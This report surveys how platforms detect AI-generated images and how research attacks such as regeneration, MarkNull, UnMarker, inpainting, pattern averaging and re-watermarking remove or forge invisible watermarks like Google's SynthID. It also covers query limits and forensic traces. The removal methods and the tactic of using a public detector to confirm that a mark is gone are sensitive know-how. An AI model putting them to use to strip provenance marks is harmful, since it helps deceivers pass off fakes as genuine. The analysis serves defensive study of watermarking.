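Most platforms say they rely on signals that the generator attached to the image. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found nine platforms that described looking for these signals, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. By checking the pixels, a platform could also find an invisible watermark in a screenshot, or signs of AI generation in a picture that never had a mark. Pinterest said it also used classifiers, programs that look for statistical signs of AI generation in images without obvious markers.

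Checking metadata takes little computation. The software reads a small part of the file and, if it finds a manifest, computes a hash and verifies a signature, which takes an ordinary processor a fraction of a second. Finding an invisible watermark takes more computation, because the software has to decode the image and run a neural network on it. It must do this for every upload, including real photographs, and repeat the work for each company's watermark. A platform that received a billion uploads a day would have to check about 11,600 a second. A ten-second video at 30 frames a second contains 300 images, although a detector may need to sample only some of them.

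Gowal and colleagues expect watermark detectors to run orders of magnitude more often than the programs that add watermarks. A generator marks an image once, while social platforms, search engines and companies collecting training data may each check it, along with everything else they handle. The researchers say detection speed may therefore often be the bottleneck, particularly because detection adds to other checks, such as verifying C2PA metadata.

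Platforms need permission to use watermark detectors as well as the computing power to run them. Computing power is probably not the only obstacle, since large platforms already process every upload to resize and compress it. OpenAI lets developers check files automatically for free within usage limits, and reserves higher limits for public-interest work such as fact-checking and research. Google's public site bans automated bulk checks. A large platform would need a separate agreement with each watermark's owner, whereas anyone can read Content Credentials without permission.

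Mistakes also deter platforms from using classifiers, which will sometimes flag real photographs and prompt complaints from their creators. A platform can easily defend a label that relies on a valid signature from OpenAI, because one won't turn up on a photograph by chance. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with a way to appeal when human-made work got an AI label. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that regulators have given no guidance on how to handle such errors.

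Some platforms have started to look beyond metadata. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of how people respond to AI labels, found no clear evidence that social platforms used detection that works without a mark. In May 2026 YouTube introduced an internal detection system, and Rijsbosch and colleagues saw the share of YouTube videos with labels rise sharply among those uploaded from July onward. In their upload test, YouTube labelled the Luma video, in which they could find no machine-readable signal. YouTube hasn't explained how the system works, but it allows for errors by letting creators remove labels that the system applied, though not labels based on more dependable signals.

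## How invisible watermarks are defeated in research

Invisible watermarks survive the screenshots and uploads that delete provenance metadata, so hiding an AI image's origin requires changing its pixels. Many changes that viewers don't notice can disrupt the pattern a detector relies on. Researchers have defeated watermarks by damaging the image, shifting it slightly, redrawing it, altering it to counter the detector's test, or adding another watermark. Most recent methods work without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermark.

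### Ordinary edits and small movements

JPEG compression saves space mainly by storing fine detail coarsely, and blurring removes fine detail, so both remove a watermark that lies only there. Developers now train watermarking models on compressed, blurred and cropped images so that the models learn to put the watermark where it will survive these changes.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks on 2,000 images. Many modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. Robustness figures are hard to interpret without the size of the test images, because watermarks survived better in large images than in small ones. Most detectors shrink an image to a fixed size before reading it, which averages out fine noise. After the same JPEG compression, detectors read an average of 80% of the hidden bits correctly in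 images 299 pixels wide and 93% in images 2,040 pixels wide.

Rotation did far more damage than compression or noise. A 30-degree turn defeated many watermarks that had withstood both, because detectors look for each part of the pattern in a particular place. Viewers would notice such a tilt, but some watermarks fail after much smaller movements.

*MarkCleaner* explains why moving an image can defeat a watermark, using the example of Tree-Ring, which hides rings in the frequencies of a diffusion model's starting noise. Software can describe any image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Moving the image changes the phases but not the amplitudes, and Tree-Ring's detector compares both with the expected pattern. When the phase of a wave with amplitude A shifts by an angle φ, the wave differs from the expected one by 2A × sin(φ/2).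 At 60 degrees, this difference equals the wave's amplitude.

In a test on 1,000 images, shifting the pictures by a few pixels and rotating them by a few degrees cut the detection rate of the Tree-Ring watermark from 100% to 60%. MarkCleaner is a neural network that learns to redraw a picture with tiny displacements. It doesn't have to invent new content, so it avoids the altered details that diffusion models often introduce.

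The usual defence is synchronisation, which lets the detector work out how the image has moved and reverse that before reading the bits. In the tests by Abud and colleagues, watermarks with synchronisation resisted rotation much better than similar ones without it. Some attack papers leave out rotation because a detector can correct for it, but many of the detectors in this benchmark didn't do so.

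### Redrawing the image

Regeneration rebuilds the marked image with a generative model. The model compresses the image into a shorter description, often adds random noise, and then produces a clean picture from the result. Its training on ordinary pictures leads it to fill in the sort of detail they have, not to restore the watermark.

Abud and colleagues found regeneration the most destructive kind of attack, especially with FLUX, a recent open image model. Larger images were only slightly more resistant, because the model redraws the content instead of adding fine noise that shrinking the image would remove. On average, regeneration left 63% of the watermark's bits correct in the smallest images and 69% in the largest.

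Software that scores a picture on its own rated the FLUX versions at or near the top, sometimes above the watermarked originals, but software that compares each version with its original measured large differences. As with inpainting, these differences matter less to someone passing off an AI image as a photograph than to someone who wants the original picture.

### Two proofs and their assumptions

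Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved a limit on what any detector can find after regeneration. Their proof covers watermarks that make only a small change to the pixels of an existing image. Three quantities matter: the total size of that change (Δ), the most by which compression can magnify it (L), and the strength of the noise added to the compressed description (σ). For any detector,

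true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false positive rate) + LΔ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a chosen point.

After compression, the marked and unmarked versions of the image are at most LΔ apart. Adding noise gives each version a spread of possible values, and the more the two spreads overlap, the harder it is for a detector to tell the versions apart. If the noise is as large as the gap, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can find at most 9.2% of marked images. With a false positive rate of one in a million, it can find fewer than one in 10,000. A secret key or a better detector can't raise these limits, because the noise has destroyed the information they would need.

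The proof doesn't guarantee a usable picture, and the noise it requires can be enormous. Suppose a watermark changes the colour values of a 512 by 512 pixel image by a typical 2.55 brightness levels, which corresponds to a fidelity of 40 decibels. Across the image's 786,432 colour values, the total change Δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is about 2,260 levels. An attacker who added noise directly to the pixels would need noise of that strength, but colour values only go up to 255. The guarantee is therefore useful only if compression has already discarded most of the watermark.

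In practice, much less noise is enough, because the proof covers even an ideal detector that has the exact picture both with and without the watermark, which real detectors don't have.

The proof also doesn't cover marks such as Tree-Ring, which change the starting noise. This produces a different picture, so no unmarked original differs from the marked image by only a few brightness levels. Zhao and colleagues suggested watermarks of this kind as a defence against their own attack.

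*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, covers watermarks built into generation. It calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably lowering quality, and it proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an output is still a good response to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, if repeated enough, can lead from one good output to practically any other.

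The attack makes a random change, keeps it if quality doesn't drop, and repeats. Eventually the output is close to a random pick from all the good responses to the prompt and no longer depends on the starting output. A detector would flag such an output only about as often as it flags unmarked ones.

Even under the theorem, the attack could take an impractical number of steps to reach an unrelated output. The picture may also change, so if the prompt asked for a red bicycle, the attack may end with a different red bicycle. An attacker who needs a particular face or scene therefore has no guarantee of keeping it. The attack was demonstrated on three text watermarks.

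### Small changes aimed at the detector

Random noise is an inefficient way to defeat a watermark detector because most of its effects cancel out. A simple detector might compute a score by adding or subtracting each of the 786,432 values in a 512-by-512 color image. Changing every value by one level in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 887, the square root of the number of values. Changing every value by one level in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 786,432, about 887 times as much, with equally faint changes to the image.

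An attacker with a copy of a watermark detector can use software to calculate which changes to a picture lower the detector's score. Attackers can't do this when the detector is private, so they use a substitute. WMForger, by Souček and colleagues (2025), uses a network trained to judge whether a picture contains artificial patterns, and alters the picture until the network rates it as clean. Abud and colleagues found that WMForger was the most efficient attack overall, and that nearly all the watermarks failed at a similar level of distortion.

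The exception was DCT CAISS, a 2011 design that spreads its 800 bits widely over the image's frequencies. About 65% of the bits were correct after the strongest version of the attack. By the coin-toss calculation, an 800-bit code needs only about 58% of its bits to be correct for a false positive rate of one in a million, so on average a detector would still have detected the watermark.

*UnMarker* (2025), by Kassis and Hengartner, describes an attack that doesn't need a substitute detector. They argue that any robust watermark must lie in the amplitudes of the waves that make up an image, because these don't change when the picture is shifted. Their program therefore changes the amplitudes as much as it can without visibly changing the picture. They call the attack universal and report that even the most resistant watermark they tested was detected in only 43% of the attacked images.

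### Nine watermarks in one comparison

*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines regeneration with optimisation. The method relies on a resemblance between an AI image and the noise it was generated from. A public diffusion model compresses the marked image and runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise. The program then treats the compressed image and the noise as long lists of numbers and adjusts the image until the two are at right angles, meaning the image resembles its own starting noise no more than any other noise. A separate penalty keeps the picture close to the marked version.

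When a watermark is added after generation, the starting noise contains no hidden pattern to disrupt. Cao and colleagues attribute MarkNull's success in those cases to compressing and rebuilding the image, which filters out patterns that natural pictures lack. MarkNull is then largely another form of regeneration.

The mathematical guarantee for the method has a gap. Two long, unrelated lists of random numbers are nearly always close to right angles to each other, but two lists at right angles may still be closely related. A watermark could survive in a relationship that this angle doesn't measure, so the test results are better evidence than the proof.

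Cao and colleagues attacked 100 images for each of nine watermarks. For the eight watermarks that hide a code, the table shows the percentage of the code's bits that were correct after each attack, beside the percentage needed for detection. Simple regeneration here means compressing and rebuilding the image once, without a diffusion model.

| Watermark | Hidden bits | Detection threshold | JPEG | Simple regeneration | UnMarker | MarkNull |
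|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWT-DCT-SVD | 48 | 69 | 99.7 | 79.0 | 100 | 55.1 |
| rivaGAN | 32 | 75 | 98.6 | 64.8 | 87.8 | 59.8 |
| HiDDeN | 48 | 69 | 77.9 | 60.8 | 63.9 | 60.6 |
| Stable Signature | 48 | 69 | 79.8 | 62.7 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| VINE | 96 | 62 | 99.7 | 96.7 | 98.6 | 64.9 |
| SleeperMark | 48 | 69 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 42.9 |
| Gaussian Shading | 256 | 65 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 41.6 |
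| PRC | 512 | 60 | 95.8 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 51.2 |
| Average | | | 93.9 | 80.2 | 91.8 | 53.1 |

The average across the eight watermarks was 99.8% before any attack. Simple regeneration lowered it to 80.2%, but the damage was uneven, and only three watermarks fell below their thresholds. MarkNull lowered the average to 53.1%, which is close to guessing, though VINE, at 64.9%, stayed above its threshold.

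Six of these eight thresholds are also lenient, accepting one false positive in a hundred, which is far too many for a large platform. Only Gaussian Shading and PRC have strict ones. At a false positive rate of one in a million, a 48-bit code needs 85% of its bits to match. HiDDeN and Stable Signature would then fail, on average, after ordinary JPEG compression, even without an attack. VINE would need about 75%, so MarkNull would defeat it too.

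Abud and colleagues measured how the detection threshold affects a 30-bit version of the HiDDeN watermark. Averaged over all their attacks, the detector found 82% of the marked images when they allowed one false positive per ten unmarked images, and 1% when they allowed one per hundred million, which requires all 30 bits to match.

A result well below 50% can also be misleading, because the attack has flipped many of the bits instead of scrambling them, and a detector can flip them back. Imprint, another attack in the comparison, left only 31.7% of Gaussian Shading's bits correct. Flipping every bit gives 68.3%, above the 65% threshold. MarkNull has a milder form of the same problem. Flipping the bits raises its results for SleeperMark and Gaussian Shading to 57.1% and 58.4%, still too low for detection. Doing the same for those two and Stable Signature raises MarkNull's average from 53%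 to 57%.

The ninth watermark, Tree-Ring, carries no message bits. The detector still found it in 43% of the images after MarkNull, at a false positive rate of 1%.

MarkNull optimises each image separately, so Cao and colleagues also trained a faster network to imitate the result in one pass. It takes half a second per image on a data-centre graphics card. On average, it left 57.1% of a watermark's bits correct, but Gaussian Shading stayed above its threshold at 70.3%, and the detector still found Tree-Ring in 63% of the images.

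Cao and colleagues describe MarkNull's damage to images as imperceptible, but their main quality score can't establish that. The score adds up five measures, each scaled between the worst and best attacks in the comparison, so it only shows how the attacks compare with one another. MarkNull scored 3.93 out of 5, narrowly ahead of ordinary diffusion-based regeneration at 3.78. In a separate test on Google's SynthID, a gentler version of MarkNull had a fidelity of 25.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 brightness levels. The resulting image is not a close copy of the original, although a redrawn texture can differ that much without looking wrong.

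The test conditions also favoured MarkNull. The images watermarked during generation came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model from 2022, and the attack used the earlier version 1.5. When Cao and colleagues attacked with FLUX instead, the three watermarks they tried still fell to between 47% and 57%, but the pictures changed more visibly.

### Why tests of UnMarker disagree

UnMarker's "universal" label fits poorly with the MarkNull comparison, where it left 91.8% of the bits correct on average and pushed only HiDDeN below its threshold. Part of the difference comes from the choice of watermarks, since Kassis and Hengartner hadn't tested VINE, SleeperMark, Gaussian Shading or PRC. The results for Tree-Ring are much closer. Cao and colleagues' detector found it in 46% of the images after UnMarker, so the attack defeated it in more than half.

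The finding that 93.4% of Stable Signature's bits survived conflicts with two others. Kassis and Hengartner count it among the watermarks they defeated, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, also found UnMarker effective against it. A different detection threshold can't explain the disagreement, because 93.4% of a 48-bit code is enough for detection even at a false positive rate of one in a million.

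The teams may not have run the same attack. Chen and colleagues say that UnMarker also crops the image, whereas Cao and colleagues mention only its two optimisation steps. The running times also suggest a difference, at about 26 seconds per image for Chen and colleagues and more than 700 for Cao and colleagues, though different image sizes or settings could account for much of that gap. UnMarker clearly works against some watermarks, but calling it "universal" is an overstatement.

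### Replacing selected pixels

Regeneration changes the whole image, including areas where changes have little effect on the watermark. Chen and colleagues instead hide part of the image and inpaint it with a model trained only on images without watermarks.

The simple version hides patches in a fixed or random arrangement, and the arrangement greatly affects detection. Chen and colleagues tested it on StegaStamp, which spreads its pattern over the broad shapes in an image. When scattered patches hid well over half of the picture, the detector still found the watermark every time, probably because enough of the pattern was visible around each patch for the model to continue it. When the same share was hidden at random or in one connected area, detection fell to between 55% and 58%.

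A more selective version replaces only the pixels that a second network predicts will have the greatest effect on the image's frequencies and general content. It replaces them one at a time. Each guess depends on earlier ones, so errors build up, and the program leaves the most influential pixels until last. Chen and colleagues prove that this order does the most damage to the watermark under their assumption that errors grow steadily. The practical benefit was small. StegaStamp was detected in 52% of images using this order, 54% using a random order and 58% using the reverse.

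The selective version reduced detection of HiDDeN to zero and of Stable Signature to 3%, while fidelity stayed above 30 decibels in every test. It took 13 seconds per image, or about 1.5 cents in graphics card rental. StegaStamp was still detected 52% of the time, but on average only 63% of its bits were correct. If it had its usual 100 bits, a platform would need 74% of them to be correct to keep false positives to one in a million, so it would probably have missed most of the images.

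The method also did poorly on anime pictures when its model was trained only on photographs, though Chen and colleagues expect that adding anime to the training data would help. They offer no specific defence, but call for more robust watermarks and for ways to recognise AI images without relying on watermarks.

### Averaging out a fixed pattern

Some watermarks, like a repeated visible logo, are vulnerable because they add nearly the same pattern to every image. In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) recovered such patterns by averaging many marked images. Subtracting the pattern from an image then removes the watermark.

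The fainter the watermark's pattern, the more images an attacker must average to find it. If brightness at one point typically varies by 60 levels between unrelated pictures, averaging 400 of them reduces that variation to 3 levels, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.6. A pattern two levels strong would stand out in the average of 10,000 but not in the average of 400. The attacker also needs an average of unmarked pictures for comparison, or an estimate of one.

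This attack fails when the pattern depends on the picture, because the varying patterns cancel out along with the content. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend watermarks that adapt to each image. They also suggest switching between several secret keys so that a collection contains a mixture of patterns, but their attack still worked on some mixed collections. For Tree-Ring, the recovered pattern was good enough to forge the mark on clean images.

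### Marking over a mark

Adding a watermark and removing one are similar problems, because both involve finding a small change that moves a detector's score, up to add the watermark or down to remove it. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) therefore tests watermarking programs as removal tools.

The most effective attack on most watermarks added after generation was to apply the same watermarking program again with a different message. The program tends to write in the same parts of the image, so the new message replaces the old one. Against marks built into generation, only one of the six programs tested, ZoDiac, worked well.

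An attacker may not know which watermark an image carries, so Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise eight watermarks from the image alone. It was right 95.3% of the time on images like those it was trained on and 87.8% on ordinary photographs from another collection. The table shows how often detectors still found each watermark in those photographs after an attack chosen using the classifier. For comparison, it also shows the results of one pass of diffusion-based regeneration, limited to do no more damage to the image than that attack.

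| Watermark | Bits correct after re-watermarking | Still detected after re-watermarking | Still detected after regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal | 51% | 3% | 8% |
| Stable Signature | 54% | 4% | 4% |
| Video Seal | 52% | 5% | 26% |
| StegaStamp | 59% | 22% | 98% |
| Tree-Ring | no code | 28% | 96% |
| ZoDiac | no code | 46% | 98% |
| WAM | 71% | 86% | 35% |
| RoSteALS | 75% | 99% | 100% |

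Bulychev and colleagues' claim that re-watermarking reliably suppresses the original signal holds for three of the watermarking methods, but detectors still found WAM and RoSteALS in most of the images. Too few of their bits were correct to recover the full message, but there were usually enough to recognise a known code.

Abud and colleagues, who didn't test ZoDiac, found built-in marks "practically immune" to a second watermark. This is consistent with Bulychev and colleagues' tests, in which only ZoDiac had much effect on built-in marks. ZoDiac adds its mark by passing the picture through a diffusion model, so regeneration probably contributes as much to its success as any clash between watermarks.

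Applying the same program a second time requires a copy of it. Researchers publish theirs, but a company can keep its own private. Another defence is a secret key, which can determine where or how the pattern is written. Abud and colleagues found that watermarks with keys could survive a second application that used a different key, but most of the neural-network watermarks they tested had no key.

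Researchers also found that many watermarks from different programs can share an image without much interference. A provider could therefore add two, so that an attacker would have to remove both, but the extra pattern would make the marks easier to see.

*The Self-Re-Watermarking Trap* (Senthuran, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark that is harder to overwrite by running the same watermarking program on the image again. The researchers limit how much the networks that write and read the mark can respond to a given change in the image, and they include re-watermarked images in the training. They derive a bound on how much of the original message survives re-watermarking, and report strong results against several forms of this attack. The bound does not cover attacks that redraw the image instead.

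## Tests against watermarks in commercial use

Most of the watermarks in these comparisons came from researchers who had published their code, so anyone could run the detector and count the surviving bits. Companies usually keep that software private, so outsiders can test a commercial watermark only through whatever checking service its owner offers. Google has offered several such services for SynthID and has published a detailed account of what it designed the watermark to withstand.

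### How Google trains SynthID

SynthID for images consists of two neural networks. The encoder adds the watermark pattern to a finished picture. The decoder serves as the detector and gives any picture a score. Google DeepMind (2023) said at the launch that it trains the two together.

Gowal and colleagues write the goal of that training as a formula. Let E be the encoder, D the decoder, x an image and t an everyday edit such as compression. Training searches for the E and D that give the lowest average value of

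error(D(t(E(x))), marked) + error(D(t(x)), unmarked)

while the visible difference between x and E(x) stays below a fixed limit. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a marked picture after an edit. The second penalises it for a false alarm on an unmarked picture after the same edit. Further penalties discourage patterns that would still work if someone moved them to a different picture.

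Test results depend on which edits the developers include. Gowal and colleagues chose 30 that are easy to make on a phone or in a social media app and leave the content recognisable. These edits include colour changes, noise, overlaid text and logos, loss of quality, spatial changes such as rotation, and combinations of these. The researchers write that other developers often overlook simple edits, including mirror flips and very small rotations.

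One test compared SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google supplies to partners, with several published watermarks on 10,000 photographs. The table shows the share of watermarked images that each detector found when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones.

| Watermark | Edits of random strength | Edits at full strength | Combined edits at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 98.06% |
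| WAM | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Video Seal | 89% | 77% | 31% |
| TrustMark | 79% | 69% | 21% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 27% |

StegaStamp resisted regeneration well in other researchers' tests, but spatial edits caused most of its losses here. After those edits, its detector found only about a quarter of the marked images. SynthID-O had the lead and also added the fewest visible flaws, based on 10,000 ratings per watermark that Google collected from people looking for flaws in pictures.

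Google chose the edits, though, and had tuned SynthID to withstand them, while the other watermarks ran with their default settings. The 0.1% false positive rate is also far too high for a large platform.

### What Google set out to defend

The training formula averages over random edits, but an attacker looks for the edit that most damages the watermark. Training for security would mean replacing the average with a maximum. Gowal and colleagues describe that problem as largely unsolved and say that perfect security is impossible.

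Google distinguishes between attackers who have a copy of SynthID's networks and those who can only use Google's services from outside. It doesn't expect to stop a determined attacker who has the networks, but it wants to make attacks from outside "computationally infeasible at scale". By that standard, SynthID could still succeed if someone with time and skill removed the watermark from a few images, provided that removing it from millions took too much computation.

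The watermark's security therefore depends largely on secrecy, which becomes harder to keep as more companies use the system. A partner that marks its own images has each picture both with and without the watermark. Gowal and colleagues warn that such pairs make attacks much easier, and that giving customers the means to produce them exposes the system to more attacks. OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao have since become customers. Fact-checkers can now check four companies' output in one place, but a method that defeats the shared watermark could work on the output of all four.

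Google also tries to keep outsiders from making their own comparisons. If a user could generate the same picture twice with different watermark patterns, the differences would reveal something about the watermark. The same model, given the same prompt and starting noise, should therefore produce exactly the same marked picture every time.

### Why old marks keep their weaknesses

Google can update the decoder at any time, because the decoder runs only when someone checks a picture. If an attack becomes common, engineers can adapt the decoder to it, and the new version also applies to pictures posted years earlier.

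Google can't replace the SynthID watermarks on images already in circulation, because copies are on phones, websites and hard drives it can't reach. A better encoder would mark only new images. Gowal and colleagues counted more than ten billion marked images and video frames in their 2025 paper. The total has since passed 100 billion, and Google has also marked 60,000 years of audio, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026).

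Any weakness in the patterns on those files will last as long as the files do. Google must also keep recognising every old pattern after it introduces a new one, which takes more computing power and makes it harder to decide what counts as a match. If a detector looked for five versions, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it could wrongly flag up to 0.5% of unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues add that versions may inherit vulnerabilities from one another. They therefore prioritise threats that must be dealt with in the encoder.

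An updated decoder can detect a watermark only if some of it remains in the image. If an attack has weakened the pattern without removing it, a picture that passes today may be detected next year, which is a risk for anyone with a reputation to lose. An update cannot recover a pattern that regeneration has replaced with new detail.

### Twenty images and a chatbot

The MarkNull paper contains the broadest outside comparison of attacks on SynthID. Cao and colleagues generated 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3 model and applied nine removal methods to them. They had no access to SynthID's decoder, so they asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether each result still carried the watermark.

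Eight of the nine methods succeeded on all 20, and only simple regeneration, without a diffusion model, failed on all of them. The eight damaged the pictures to very different degrees, with scores from 1.21 to 3.87 on the researchers' relative quality score, which runs to 5. MarkNull scored highest, and a method that redraws the picture as if it were the next frame of a video scored lowest. Simple regeneration did the least damage of all nine, with a score of 4.07.

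SynthID survived weak regeneration of this type, which Gowal and colleagues at Google had specifically tested for and made sure it could withstand. It failed against attacks that redrew or altered the picture more thoroughly.

Cao and colleagues attribute SynthID's vulnerability to the fact that it adds its mark after generation. Their results partly support this. Ordinary diffusion-based regeneration defeated SynthID every time but left at least 96% of the bits correct in SleeperMark, Gaussian Shading and PRC, which build the mark into generation. However, it reduced bit accuracy to chance in a fourth such watermark, Stable Signature, and the paper's own attack, MarkNull, brought all four below their detection thresholds. Building the mark into generation would probably have protected SynthID against some of these attacks, though not against MarkNull.

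Because the test used only 20 pictures, a method with a perfect score might still fail on up to about 14% of pictures. At that failure rate, it would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding on all 20. By the same calculation, simple regeneration, which never worked here, might work on up to about 14% of pictures.

The choice of Gemini as the judge is a bigger problem. The Intercept (2026) used it in January to check a doctored photo that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first answered that the photo showed signs of manipulation with Google's AI, but in the third test it answered that Google's AI had not made the photo. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, described Gemini mixing up results within one conversation and consistently producing false positives and false negatives under certain conditions.

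If Cao and colleagues checked several pictures in the same conversation, one answer could have influenced the next, which might have produced a run of identical answers. However, Gemini recognised the mark in all 20 pictures after simple regeneration, so it wasn't answering "no" to everything. The test is good evidence that current methods can defeat SynthID, but it doesn't reliably measure how often they succeed.

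### Other outside results

Cao and colleagues call their study the first to attack a commercial watermark for AI images, but Kassis and Hengartner had already tried UnMarker on SynthID. *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, an announcement from the pair's own institution, the University of Waterloo, reports that UnMarker succeeded more than 50% of the time on different AI models, including SynthID. That is a much weaker claim than Cao and colleagues' 20 successes out of 20 with the same attack. The small sample and the different ways of checking could explain much of the gap. The two groups may also have run UnMarker differently, as their conflicting results for Stable Signature suggest.

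Press coverage of SynthID has been more favorable. Ars Technica published *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (July 2026), and *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, a French report under the same headline, describes the mark as particularly resistant to edits and compression. This agrees with Google's own benchmark. It is also consistent with the research attacks, because SynthID is hard to remove with ordinary photo apps but much easier to remove with a method designed to do so.

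Google aims to make watermark removal too expensive at scale. The faster version of MarkNull takes half a second per image, so it could process a million images in about six days on one graphics card. Computing costs alone wouldn't prevent someone from trying this. MarkNull's faster version succeeded on all 20 pictures, but that success rate might not hold over a million images.

Other companies' watermarks have had less scrutiny, and some would probably do worse. Gowal and colleagues note that Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, used an older type of watermark that hides its code in an image's frequencies. Cao and colleagues tested a design of this type, DWT-DCT-SVD, and found that changing an image's brightness or contrast made detection no better than chance. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang report an attack that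 completely breaks Google's separate watermark for written text.

### The reverse-engineering claim of April 2026

In April 2026 a software developer using the name Aloshdenny published code and an article claiming to have worked out how SynthID marks images. The developer said the code could weaken the watermark in an image or add it to one that never had it, and that the work required no inside access. Google denied that the code could reliably remove SynthID.

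The developer didn't claim to have erased the watermark, so the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* describes the watermark as "partially removed", enough to get past detectors with little visible damage. SmartCompany's *Neural Notes* (2026) also reports that the mark couldn't be cleanly removed, but concludes that its limits were becoming easier to map. By that account, the developer had kept the decoder from detecting the mark but left part of the pattern in the image, where an updated decoder might find it.

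Blockchain.News' *Google SynthID Watermark Under Fire* (2026) reports a success rate of 16%, the only one in circulation, from a thread on X. At that rate, the detector would still find the watermark in about five of every six images. Neither the developer nor Google produced an independent test at the time, so the figure is a poor basis for judging either side's case.

The claim that outsiders can add the mark could matter more than the claim that they can remove it. If they could add a convincing mark to any photograph, despite Google's training against copied patterns, a positive result would be much weaker evidence that an image was AI-generated.

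### What a public detector gives away

Gowal and colleagues described their security aims in 2025, before Google opened its detector to everyone in October 2026. Voss (2026) reports in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* that the detector receives more than a million requests a day across Google's services. It can show which regions of a partly edited picture carry the watermark.

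Watermark checks give fact-checkers a quick way to settle some cases. In *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact used a SynthID result to show that a widely shared crowd scene was made or edited with Google's AI. In July Snopes found the mark in a fake hospital picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, as eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reported. The public can now repeat such checks without having to trust the fact-checker, and Maldita.es' *SynthID* (2026) explains the method and the detector's limits to Spanish readers.

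Wider use also reveals errors. Two weeks after the website opened, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Those denials don't prove the detector wrong, because someone can use an AI editing feature without realising it. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the results were mistakes. Even at the 0.1% false positive rate used in Google's benchmark, a detector that checked a million unmarked files a day would label about 1,000 of them as AI-generated.

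The same website lets someone who has tried to remove a watermark check whether it worked. Without a detector, they would have to guess, and might damage the picture more than necessary to be safe or post it with the mark intact. Being able to check also makes unreliable methods useful. If a method worked 16% of the time and each attempt were independent, ten tries would have an 83% chance of at least one success, which the detector could identify. Repeated attempts on one picture may all fail for the same reason, but someone who doesn't need a particular fake can try a different picture.

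When a detector finds no watermark in a fake image, that result can be used to promote the image as real. iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026) calls Google's detector a trap because it can give deceivers a certificate of authenticity. Ziv's *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (2026) argues more broadly that such tools create false confidence in whatever appears genuine. Careful wording on the results page would help the person who runs the check, but not the many others who see only a screenshot of the result beside the picture.

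### Limits on checking, and their cost

Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries a detector accepts in a given time. This works best against attackers who study the detector by submitting many slightly different pictures, which typically takes thousands of queries. At 20 queries a day, an attack that needed 5,000 would take one account 250 days. Opening more accounts would shorten that, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to create in bulk.

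A query limit doesn't stop someone who has one finished fake and needs only a single check. It also restricts honest users, such as a newsroom that may want to check hundreds of pictures on the day of an election or an earthquake, or a platform that needs to check every upload. OpenAI's images can go through either its own checker or Google's. OpenAI allows automated checks and Google's website doesn't, so query limits protect these images only as much as the looser checker's limit does.

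Detectors can also give attackers less to work with by answering only yes or no, instead of providing a score or a map of the marked regions. But fact-checkers need the map to tell whether AI generated a whole photograph or only retouched its background, which is often the point in dispute. Declining to answer in borderline cases would keep an attacker from getting a clear answer about a partly removed watermark, but it would also leave more checks unresolved for everyone else.

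A company could keep a second, more sensitive detector for its own investigations and for trusted partners. Someone whose picture passed the public check then couldn't be sure that it would pass the private one. But the public would get the weaker service, and the company would eventually have to explain why its private detector had flagged a picture that its public one had cleared.

The older arrangement, which gave access only to approved journalists and researchers, helps attackers less than any of these. But it leaves most people relying on someone else's word, and it fails if one approved user shares access. Gowal and colleagues hope that future watermarks will use cryptographic signatures to let the public verify a mark safely. A signature could make marks harder to forge, but attackers could still tell when they had removed one, because any detector useful to the public has to give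 a different result once the mark is gone.

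## Traces that removal leaves

Even if a watermark detector finds nothing in an image, the image may show signs of processing. Removing an invisible watermark changes pixels across much of the picture and leaves patterns that untouched photographs don't have. A generative model that redraws the image leaves faint regularities or smooths it slightly, while an attack aimed at a watermark detector adds fine noise. Viewers may not notice these forensic traces, but a neural network can learn to recognise them. Here, "trace detector" means such a network, as distinct from a program that looks for the watermark itself.

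### Catching a known remover

*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) tested six removers from four families. UnMarker changes the pixels directly, two regenerate the image, and two disturb the noise that a diffusion model could have generated it from. The sixth, based on the attack in *Watermarks in the Sand*, inpaints small patches 50 times in succession.

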